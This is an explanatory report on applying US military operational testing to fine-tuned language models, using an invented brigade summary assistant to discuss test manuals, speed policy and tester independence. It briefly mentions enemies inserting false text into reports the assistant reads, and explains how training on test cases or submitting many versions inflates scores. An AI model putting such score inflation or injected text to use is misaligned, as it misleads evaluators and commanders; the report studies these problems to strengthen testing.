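# Adapting Weapon-System Operational Testing to Fine-Tuned Language Models

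## What is operational testing, and what makes a fine-tuned language model hard to test?

Operational testing means having typical users try a complete military system in realistic conditions to see whether it helps them do their mission. Each American armed service has an operational test agency, independent of the people who develop its equipment, that plans and runs these tests. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "test director") oversees the tests and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The practice developed through testing aircraft, missiles, radars and armoured vehicles.

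A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Armed forces want such models for staff work, and before they rely on one, someone has to judge whether it works for its intended users. Operational testing is the obvious practice to borrow. Four decades of law and debate have dealt with who may judge a new system and on what evidence, but most of that experience comes from systems that change slowly.

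### Why Congress created a test director

Before 1983 no single Pentagon office managed operational testing. Each service planned, ran and reported its own tests, and the testers often answered to the organisation developing the weapon, according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to send it operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign testing to commands independent of the developers. But a service could still overrule its own testers and choose what to tell Congress.

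In June 1983, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified to a Senate committee about how the military tested weapons and reported the results. According to *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983), the Navy's own test force had evaluated the F/A-18 fighter in the attack role in 1982, found its range inadequate and recommended against approving it for service. In December 1982 the Navy still recommended full production, reasoning that it had fixed the problems or soon would. The data sheet on the aircraft that went to Congress left out the range limits, and the sheet on the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, left out its armour deficiencies and its lack of room for troops.

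Conahan also complained that tests were unrealistic. Test ranges used simulators to imitate enemy equipment, and as of 1981 these covered 61 percent of the surface-to-air missile radars on the list of potential threats, 14 percent of the ground-based jammers and none of the airborne ones. Those gaps came from planning and funding, and better simulators would not have fixed the F/A-18's data sheet. The National Research Council traced the reporting problem to incentives. Programme managers earn promotion by getting a weapon to its next milestone, so their staffs have a reason to hold back results that could delay it. According to the council, a primary reason Congress created the test director was that it recognised this incentive. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) likewise points to conflicts of interest among the officials who had overseen testing until then.

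Senators Roth, Kassebaum and Grassley helped write the 1983 law, according to a fellow author who was trying to stop a conference committee from repealing it (Congressional Record, 1995). Under section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, as printed in August 2025, the President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director may take views straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, but Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that workforce cuts have since weakened the office's oversight.

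### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing comes first. It checks a system against its specification while engineers can still change the design cheaply, and much of it takes place in laboratories or on instrumented ranges under controlled conditions. Contractors and government staff both conduct it, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains, but only the government conducts operational testing, which takes place before full-rate production or deployment. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds adversarial and continuous testing to the developmental stage to prepare for the operational test.

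The statute defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". An expert factory engineer is not a typical user. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. For software, an earlier Pentagon instruction, reproduced in the Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, counts typical users doing operational tasks as part of the system under test, along with the software's manuals, training and helpdesk.

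A dispute over a radar jammer shows how much the two kinds of question can differ. The original plan for testing the jammer on the F-14D fighter would have checked only whether it was compatible with the aircraft's electronics. GAO reported in 1997 that the test director's office insisted on testing whether an F-14D survived better with the jammer than without it, which took 18 more test flights.

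### One test, from plan to report

Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that took effect that December, the operational test agency first writes a plan that states the test's purpose, place, schedule and resources, the data the testers will collect and why, and the test's known limitations. If the programme is on the director's oversight list, the plan must reach the director at least 30 days before the test starts, and the test cannot begin until the director approves the plan.

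Much of the argument happens at this stage. When the Army prepared to test the AH-64D Longbow Apache, an attack helicopter, the director's office insisted that a company flying the older AH-64A go through the same gunnery and force-on-force exercises. According to GAO's 1997 account, testers recorded 300 instances of lethality and no cases of hitting friendly forces for the new helicopter, compared with 75 and 34 for the old one. Without the AH-64A results, nobody could have said whether 300 was a good number.

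Officials next hold a readiness review, where they go through the developmental results, the remaining technical risks and the safety certifications. The agency then confirms that the system is in the planned configuration. Trained operators use a system representative of the one troops will receive to carry out whole missions against a realistic threat, with the other equipment they would normally depend on. In an overseen test, the director must agree to any changes and the test lead must sign them, so the agency cannot quietly drop an event that is going badly. If required data are missing, the test stays incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

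A "scoring conference" then decides which suspect events count as failures. The National Research Council described it as a group of six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and the programme manager's representatives. Even with hardware, people have to negotiate over what a failure is. The agency and the director's staff then analyse the data separately. An early GAO review, in 1987, found that the director's office had copied many of its reports verbatim from the services' own documents.

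The analysis leads to three main judgements:

- **Effectiveness** is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in the face of an enemy and of other constraints. The definition concerns the unit, so a good machine that confuses its crew can fail.
- **Suitability** is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and keep it there. It takes in reliability, availability, maintenance, safety, training, documentation and the human interface.
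- **Survivability** is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission afterwards. Cyberattack counts as well as gunfire.

Weapons are also judged on lethality. The agency's report sets out the test conditions, data, limitations and recommendations. It goes to the service chief, the programme manager and the director, who writes a separate report.

### What the report decides

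Section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the director to give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary may attach comments to the director's report, but the defence committees in Congress must receive the same text the Secretary received. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches) until the director has submitted the report and the committees have it.

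Production must therefore wait for a report, but this section does not require the report to be favourable. If the director finds a weapon unsuitable, the Pentagon can still decide to buy it in quantity, though Congress will have the finding. GAO reported in 1997 that the office could reduce the risk of inadequate testing but could not ensure that only proven systems went forward. The Pentagon may even send a system into operational use before the production decision, in which case the director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. The National Research Council observed that many officials nevertheless treat the test as a final examination that a system passes or fails.

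Operational test findings can be narrower than a pass or a fail, restricting one use of a system without affecting its others. The director's office forced testing of the C-17 transport aircraft, and the tests confirmed limits on mass parachute drops from aircraft flying in close formation. When GAO reported in 1997, the Army had still not approved such drops.

### The parts of a language-model system

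Suppose a contractor builds a staff assistant for an Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers. The brigade's battalions send its headquarters reports around the clock on enemy sightings, casualties, fuel, ammunition and blocked roads. The assistant drafts a one-page summary of each batch. A watch officer, who runs the headquarters for that shift, corrects the draft and passes it to the commander. This example is invented, but its elements are ordinary.

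The contractor starts from a base model, a general-purpose language model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To fine-tune it, the contractor collects passages of doctrine and a few thousand old batches of reports, each paired with the summary that a staff officer wrote from it. For each pair, the training software works out how probable the model makes every successive fragment of the officer's summary, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. In symbols, it reduces the loss

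$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the batch of reports, $y_t$ is the fragment at position $t$ of the officer's summary, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula measures truth. It rewards resemblance to what officers wrote, so if they habitually rounded enemy numbers up, the model will tend to do so too. The adjustments also spread across a great many weights at once. Engineers cannot read off from the new numbers which abilities improved and which got worse, and have to run the model to find out.

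Fine-tuning fixes the model's knowledge at a date, but a brigade's orders change daily, so designers add retrieval. The system stores documents, here the current orders, the brigade's standing procedures and a list of local place names, and splits them into passages. Software converts each passage and incoming report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pastes the passages that most closely match the reports into the model's input. A clerk who uploads a new order in the morning can therefore change the afternoon's summaries without changing the model's weights, and can make them worse by forgetting to delete the old order.

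System instructions are text that the developer places before every input. They might tell the assistant to give a grid reference for each sighting and to list casualties first. Users do not normally see them, and editing one sentence can affect every summary the assistant drafts.

Finally, the output depends on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random. Suppose the reports disagree about the state of a bridge, and the model gives "intact" a probability of 70 percent, "damaged" 25 percent and "destroyed" 5 percent. About three in ten drafts written from those same reports will then describe the bridge as damaged or destroyed. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the spread by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one. At $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities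 become about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely fragment, which makes the drafts more consistent but doesn't make "intact" any more likely to be right.

| Part | Who might change it | What the watch officer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Vendor or contractor | Nothing directly, if the product keeps its name |
| Fine-tuned weights | Contractor | Nothing directly |
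| Document store | Contractor or brigade clerks | Little, unless the screen shows which passages the system used |
| System instructions | Contractor or administrator | Nothing directly, though the layout of drafts may shift |
| Temperature | Contractor or administrator | Perhaps more or less variety when repeating a request |
| Screen and working procedures | Contractor or headquarters | The change itself |

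The officer could notice that the drafts had got worse only after a series of visible errors, and a summary that leaves out a report looks as complete as one that includes it.

### The missile and the staff assistant

A missile has a fixed design and a defined task. Its engineers can list the main conditions that affect it, such as range, altitude, weather and countermeasures, and testers can spread their shots across those conditions. They can usually tell whether a shot hit. Most importantly, the missile that a crew fires two years later is nearly identical to the ones tested. The contrast with a fine-tuned language model is one of degree, since missiles get software updates and factories change their methods. The Pentagon's instruction requires programmes to report major manufacturing changes that may affect performance, so that officials can decide whether the test plan still holds.

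The staff assistant differs from this picture in three ways, and the random variation in its drafts is probably the least serious. Missiles also miss at random, so testers fire more than one, and they can run the same batch of reports through the assistant many times for very little money.

Testing is harder when the input is open-ended, because no short list of conditions covers what might arrive. A tired sergeant might misspell a village, use a private abbreviation, or report a second sighting of the same three vehicles in a way that reads like a sighting of three more. Two good officers would also write different summaries of the same batch of reports, so there may be no single correct summary to compare the model's draft with.

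Frequent model replacement also makes testing harder. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so a test lasting several months is a small part of the schedule. The Pentagon's procurement route for software already calls for new capabilities at least once a year, and a base-model vendor may release a successor within months. The contractor's fine-tuning consists of changes to the old model's weights, so it generally has to be redone on the new model. The instruction provides for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of systems built on artificial intelligence but leaves the details to a companion manual.

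The three judgements carry over fairly easily. For effectiveness, testers would ask whether a staff with the assistant gives the commander a more accurate or faster picture than a staff without it, much as they compared the two Apaches. Suitability would cover whether the night shift can use the assistant with ordinary training and a failing network, and survivability would include whether it still works when an enemy gets false text into the reports. The statute's phrase "actually tested" is harder to apply. To give it a meaning, testers would have to record one configuration, the exact version of every part in the table, and keep it unchanged until the test ended. The director's opinion would then apply to that configuration, and the brigade could be using a different one by the time the report reached Congress.

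## Do the Pentagon's test rules cover language models?

The rules mostly do not cover language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the test director's office's manual on the operational testing of artificial intelligence. Its paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". Generative AI means models that produce new text, images or sound, so the manual does not cover the brigade's staff assistant. In the same paragraph, the office commits to updating the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

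The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples paired with correct answers. The contractor's fine-tuning is supervised in this sense, since each old batch of reports comes with an officer's summary, but the assistant is generative because it writes free text. The exclusion would be harder to apply if the contractor fine-tuned the same base model only to mark each incoming report "urgent" or "routine", because testers could score the result with the measures the manual names.

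Suppose a night's traffic contains 50 urgent reports, and the model marks 40 reports as urgent, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "urgent" labels that are correct, is 30/40, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of urgent reports that it caught, is 30/50, or 60 percent. Nobody can score a one-page summary as simply right or wrong, which is probably much of the reason for the exclusion.

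The planning rules nevertheless direct testers to allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Generative models fail in this way, so the drafters evidently had language models in mind, at least in passing, but they offered no procedure for them.

Some operational testing rules still apply to language models. The statutes make no exception for generative AI in the programmes they cover, the general instruction of December 2024 applies, and the Pentagon has a companion manual on testing software. However, the instruction left the AI-specific detail to a manual that does not cover language models, so a programme manager who wants to field one has to work out which parts of that manual to borrow.

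### Whether the exclusion still stands

In March 2026 Carroll Quade, who was then performing the test director's duties, promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The promise appears in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the test director's office (DOT&E). GAO noted in the same month that the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies, but GAO's recommendation was about involving testers earlier in a programme and did not concern generative AI.

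The AI manual had not changed by mid-July 2026. The Pentagon, which began calling itself the Department of War in 2025, keeps an official list of its manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The list shows amendments to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but none to this one. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, shows no operational test policy newer than December 2024. The department did issue a manual on developmental cyber testing in February 2026.

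An overhaul might follow Quade's report, which says the office wants to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early field use, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would get far more evidence this way about a language model that changes every few months than they would from one scheduled trial, although some of it would come from the company whose product is being tested.

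### What the manual requires of other AI systems

A programme that follows the manual keeps four kinds of dataset. Developers fit the model to training data. They use validation data, drawn from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control training. Developers and testers share a test dataset so that both measure the finished model the same way. Only the testers hold the independent test set, which shares no examples with the other three, includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and should grow more comprehensive over time.

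The contractor could easily divide its old batches of reports into the three shared groups, and the operational test agency could collect its own batches from exercises that the contractor never saw. The base model is harder to deal with because its vendor trained it on an enormous body of text, which may include published doctrine or accounts of past exercises that a tester would naturally borrow from. The manual requires the programme manager to give testers access to training data. The contractor can hand over its few thousand pairs but may have no right to the vendor's text. In that case, testers could rule out overlap with the fine-tuning examples but not with the base model's training data. Writing new test cases would be the obvious precaution.

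The documentation requirements apply to language models with little difficulty. A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card records a model's intended uses, its limitations and its measured performance in various conditions. The staff assistant would need a card for its whole configuration, since the model is only one part of it. Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain the model, and track versions of both the model and the data.

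Testers must consider that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. The staff assistant's output also varies randomly from one draft to the next.

Several requirements concern a system already in use:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the staff assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Log drafts, officers' corrections and changes to any part | Officers correct only the errors they notice |
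| Criteria that trigger new testing | Agree in advance which changes count, such as a new base model | A vendor might alter a hosted model without notice |
| Ability to return to an earlier version | Store old weights, instructions and documents together | The vendor may have withdrawn the old base model |
| Detection of data drift, a change in incoming data over time | Compare current reports with those in the test | Free text offers no short list of quantities to compare |
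| Evaluation of users' response to unexpected behaviour | Watch officers deal with faulty drafts | It takes trained staff away from other work |

The manual also names software-testing techniques, some easier to apply to the assistant than others. Fuzz testing feeds a system random or unexpected inputs, which for the assistant could be garbled grid references and half-finished messages. Combinatorial testing covers the possible interactions among a system's input parameters. It suits a radio with four switches, but a sergeant's report has no fixed parameters, so testers would have to define some, such as length, subject and the number of contradictions. Differential testing compares similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two good summaries may differ in nearly every sentence, so testers would have to compare particular facts, such as whether each draft describes the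 bridge as intact.

### Guidance that partly fills the gap

Programmes can also turn to guidebooks. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and software, instructions and manuals set out what a programme must do, and guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that February, could help a contractor find faults before an operational test, but it does not supply the missing operational procedure. The office responsible for the guidebook says on its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the necessary methods and tools are "still emerging".

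Other guidance comes from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. The operational test manual makes the CDAO's head responsible for issuing test methods and best practices for AI, and refers programmes to the office's Responsible AI toolkit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026, describes the framework behind that toolkit. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. The services and agencies carry out the guidance the CDAO writes, and find their own staff to do so.

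Testers can use principles of this kind to decide what to ask for. Traceability, for example, justifies demanding a record of which passages the staff assistant retrieved for each summary, but it doesn't help testers decide how many omitted casualty reports are too many. The office overseeing responsible use also has few people to work out such details. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. According to GAO, the department was then reporting 378 uses of AI.

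Britain's Ministry of Defence addressed the matter through a general policy. Its directive JSP 936, issued in November 2024, covers dependable AI across British defence. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. It gives clearer guidance on who is responsible for a language model than on how to test one.

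### The policy of speed

American policy has meanwhile moved towards faster deployment. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a memorandum setting out an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that commercial models improve very quickly, and that troops should not have to work with models "months or years old". He accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

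Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, can waive non-statutory requirements. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech.

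The board cannot waive the sections of *Title 10* that require the test director's report before full-rate production, but the AI manual and the general instruction on operational testing are not statutes. Under the manual, only the test director can grant exceptions for programmes on the oversight list. The strategy does not specify what happens if the director and the board disagree. According to GAO, the CDAO has reported since August 2025 to the under secretary who runs the board. The same official therefore oversees both an office that writes AI test guidance and a board that removes obstacles to deployment.

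A conventional operational test would not fit into 30 days. For a programme on the oversight list, the director's 30 days' notice of the test plan would alone use up the whole period. Testers might avoid this delay by having the director approve a standing plan for a series of versions, but they would still need time to repeat the fine-tuning on each new base model and run the trial.

Under the strategy, the department is to learn whether AI works through continuous field experiments in its units, with feedback "within days not years". The CDAO is to judge success by measures of usage and mission impact. The most visible product is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives personnel access to commercial models. It launched in December 2025 and is meant for all three million civilian and military staff. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that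 it had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026.

Bringing a new company onto the platform has taken longer than 30 days. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July 2026. It arrived on 31 August, when officials announced both ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT's approval, which covers only unclassified work, followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security tests show whether a product is safe to put on a network but do not measure its effectiveness.

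### What the presidential memorandum adds

In June 2026 President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), a memorandum known as NSPM-11. It calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to change their procurement processes accordingly. Another of its four main policies, assurance, requires agencies to use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to ensure, among other things, the reliability and integrity of their AI.

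One clause would help anyone trying to test a fixed configuration. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on. If the Army wrote that into the staff assistant's contract, the vendor could not quietly replace the base model after the test. The clause does not cover changes the government makes itself, such as a brigade clerk uploading the wrong order.

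The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. These methods could supply much of what the operational test manual lacks. But White House officials review them first, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", so contractors and outside researchers may never see some of them. A planned test range for AI depends on funding from Congress.

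### The dispute over speed

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the policy but agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal. Jordan Kane is a former adviser to a government watchdog on Afghanistan, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They object that the Pentagon removed procedures without building the capacity to evaluate what it was deploying. A board that waives a test requirement still cannot supply the machine learning engineers, computing power or usable data that evaluation needs.

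Kane and Chaudhry distinguish an authorisation to operate from a capability evaluation. An authorisation to operate is a judgement about whether software endangers the network that hosts it. It can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the version under review may be obsolete, so they would make provisional authorisations the default for fast-changing models. A capability evaluation tests whether the system does what the vendor claims, in which conditions, and how it fails. They would keep this evaluation however fast the security process becomes.

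According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. In the last public test of Maven's ability to identify objects, in 2024, it was correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. That test measured image recognition rather than a language model's performance, and Maven may have improved a good deal since. Kane and Chaudhry argue that no independent measurement shows whether it has.

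They also argue that haste is self-defeating, because operators bypass tools they do not trust. The growth of GenAI.mil is some evidence against this, since well over a million people took it up in about seven months. But people can open an account without relying on the answers, and they may be more willing to trust a model with a routine letter than with a casualty report.

Kane and Chaudhry are less exact about NSPM-11. They attribute the one-month deadline to both the memorandum and the January strategy, but the memorandum's public text contains no such deadline. They are right that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work, although it does specify who must write the test methods.

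The best counterargument is that delay also does harm. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has emphasised that the department historically under-deployed AI. While testers examine a new model, the old one keeps making mistakes. Suppose the staff assistant drafts ten summaries a day and leaves an important report out of 4 percent of them. During a 90-day wait for a new version, 36 of its 900 summaries will omit an important report. If the new version's rate is 2 percent, the wait has caused 18 avoidable omissions.

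But if the successor's rate is 6 percent, switching at once adds 18. The case for switching quickly depends on new versions usually being better at the particular job. General-purpose models have improved so quickly that this is a reasonable assumption on average. It is less safe for a fine-tuned system, because the contractor's fine-tuning may not work as well on the new base model.

The strategy relies on feedback from the field to catch a bad version. This works for errors that users can see, such as a wrong date in a letter. Omissions from a summary are harder to spot, so a version could score well on usage while leaving the commander worse informed. A measure of mission impact would catch the omissions only if someone tested the summaries by comparing them with the original reports.

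The Pentagon's first AI chief has suggested bringing that test closer to the users. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the former chief doubted that every update must go back to a central facility in wartime, and wondered whether units should have their own qualified AI testers, perhaps with a patch like Top Gun graduates wear. A qualified officer could run a new version of the staff assistant on a reserved set of batches in an afternoon. This would meet much of Kane and Chaudhry's objection if the Army trained the officers and someone kept the test sets current, but they say the department lacks those kinds of capacity.

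The two sides are closer on unclassified drafting, which is much of what GenAI.mil is for. Trying a model first and correcting it later is a defensible way to learn there. Kane and Chaudhry have the better argument for target lists and for summaries that commanders use to move troops, because the errors are harder to see and some are irreversible.

### What Congress has required

Congress has already ordered some of the missing capacity. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, provided for a sandbox for testing AI, a cross-functional team to evaluate models and a subcommittee to clarify who is accountable for overseeing AI. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the department had set up none of them. The act also directed the department to establish an AI institute at a university, though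 its mandate is research and workforce development rather than standing evaluation of models. Finally, the act wrote into law continuous security authorisation and mutual recognition of authorisations between services.

Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill on commercial frontier models that the military already uses. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would direct the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Also in October, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that it had left undone.

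## Who could test these models independently?

Congress made the test director independent of the officials who buy weapons. Tests of language models need a further protection, because a developer can spoil a test without pressuring the testers, simply by training the model on the test cases. This raises the model's score but may not make it better at anything else.

Suppose testers have 200 batches of reports, and the brigade's staff assistant writes an acceptable summary for 80 percent of batches like these. The contractor has seen 50 of the 200 and fine-tunes the model until it handles all 50. The model now passes those 50 and 80 percent of the other 150. Its score rises to 85 percent (170 of 200), but the commander still gets an acceptable summary 80 percent of the time. This can happen without cheating, since the contractor may have properly obtained the 50 batches from the records of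 an exercise.

### Four parts of independence

A tester's independence depends on who pays the tester, who chooses the test cases, who sees the results first and who can publish them. A tester can be independent in some of these ways but not others. The Navy's test force was free to find fault with the F/A-18 in 1982, but the Navy decided what Congress heard about it.

A tester paid by the contractor has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if the model changes every few months, because each new version brings another fee. The tester also needs enough money to write new test cases, which takes experienced officers' time. A tester without that budget will reuse last year's cases, which the developer may have seen by now.

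**Choice of cases.** Contractors who pick the test cases will tend to pick the kind they prepared for. Under the Department of Defense's AI test manual, testers can leave the independent test set with a "trusted agent" who handles it for them. Language-model testers could borrow this arrangement almost unchanged. For the staff assistant, the agent would collect batches from a recent exercise that the contractor did not attend. The contractor would hand over one configuration, and the agent would run it on computers the contractor could not access. The operational test agency would get the full results.

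A contractor who sees every failed case before the official report can train on those cases and then argue that the report is out of date. Seeing only the scores can also give the contractor an advantage. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and chance alone decides which of the 200 batches each version gets wrong. The best of the 20 will score about 85 percent on average. If the contractor submits only that version for approval, its score will overstate its quality, even though nobody outside the agency has read any of the cases. The agency can limit the number of submissions and keep some cases for a final run.

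The contractor needs to see some failures to fix them. The agency could release a few failed cases and remove them from the test set, as long as someone keeps writing replacements.

Congress and other brigades thinking of buying the assistant cannot easily repeat the test, so they depend on what the tester is allowed to tell them. Testers can publish their methods, totals and typical errors, but they should withhold the test cases, because the vendor of the next base model might collect them from the internet and train on them.

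### The test director's staff

The test director's office comes closest to having all four parts of independence, but it has lost half its civilian posts. GAO counted them in a review published in June 2026:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
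| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The land warfare staff, whose numbers have recovered least, would presumably test an Army brigade's staff assistant. The cyber assessment staff is nearly back to its old size, so the office is probably better able to judge whether an enemy could break into the assistant than whether the assistant helps a headquarters.

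The office also oversees fewer programmes, down 35 percent from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the cuts, it had about three programmes for every authorised civilian post. With the shorter list, it had almost six per post when there were 30 posts, and it has nearly four now that there are 45.

Secretary Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum dated 27 May. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly. He kept 30 civilian and 15 military posts, put the office's senior executives on leave, and ordered the office to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

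Hegseth also chose Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for testing, to perform the director's duties. Quade did so until at least March 2026, so the official judging the Secretary's weapons was someone the Secretary had picked without the Senate's consent.

Some of the work was probably redundant, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. But part of the duplication is deliberate, because Congress did not trust the services to report on themselves.

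The action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. The officers had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a weapon whose faults they had missed, though undocumented faults are hard to count. One established effect was a work stoppage on a support contract, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

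Even a fully staffed office might never review the staff assistant, because the strictest statutory requirements apply to major programmes and a text-drafting tool for headquarters could easily be too small to count as one. Action officers also worried that the services might use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster procurement route, to avoid some operational testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

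The CDAO is the other obvious candidate, but most of its responsible-AI posts were empty too. GAO reported in October 2026 that the council where the services share problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. GAO recommended that the office settle the council's roles and meeting schedule and address its staffing needs, and the department agreed.

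Conflicting duties are another difficulty, besides staffing. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division had to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while also streamlining policy barriers. The division's leaders would find it awkward to report that a model they had helped hurry through did not work.

### Access to a commercial model

An independent tester also needs access to the system. If the contractor built the staff assistant on a base model with downloadable weights, the agency can copy the whole system onto government computers. It can then compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The brigade can compute the hash again a year later to check whether it has the model the agency tested.

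Many leading commercial models run only on their vendors' servers or on servers the vendors manage for the government. A contractor may fine-tune such a model through the vendor's service without ever having the weights. The agency then has only a product name and perhaps a version number to identify the model. It could send the same hundred requests every week and look for changes in the answers, but the answers vary at random anyway, so a small change in the model would be hard to notice.

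Hosting also threatens the secrecy of the withheld test set, because the vendor receives every test case that the agency sends to its server. The vendor may sincerely promise not to store the cases or train on them, but the agency could not easily check. Running the model on government-controlled computers removes most of this problem, which is a good reason to insist on it for the test even if the brigade will later use an ordinary hosted version. In that case, testers would also have to establish that the two versions were the same.

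Training data is harder to obtain than weights because the text used to train a base model is commercially valuable. A vendor that refuses to hand it over might still let the trusted agent visit, search the training text for passages from the test cases, and take away only the list of matches. That search would find copied text but could miss paraphrases.

All of this depends on what the government wrote into the contract. For the staff assistant, the Army would want:

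- the right to run its own tests and to report the results to Congress and other buyers, since software licences have sometimes forbidden customers to publish performance tests
- a named version that the vendor keeps available for a stated period, with notice before any change
- a ban on storing test inputs or training on them
- access to the contractor's fine-tuning examples, and a way to check the base model's training text for overlap.

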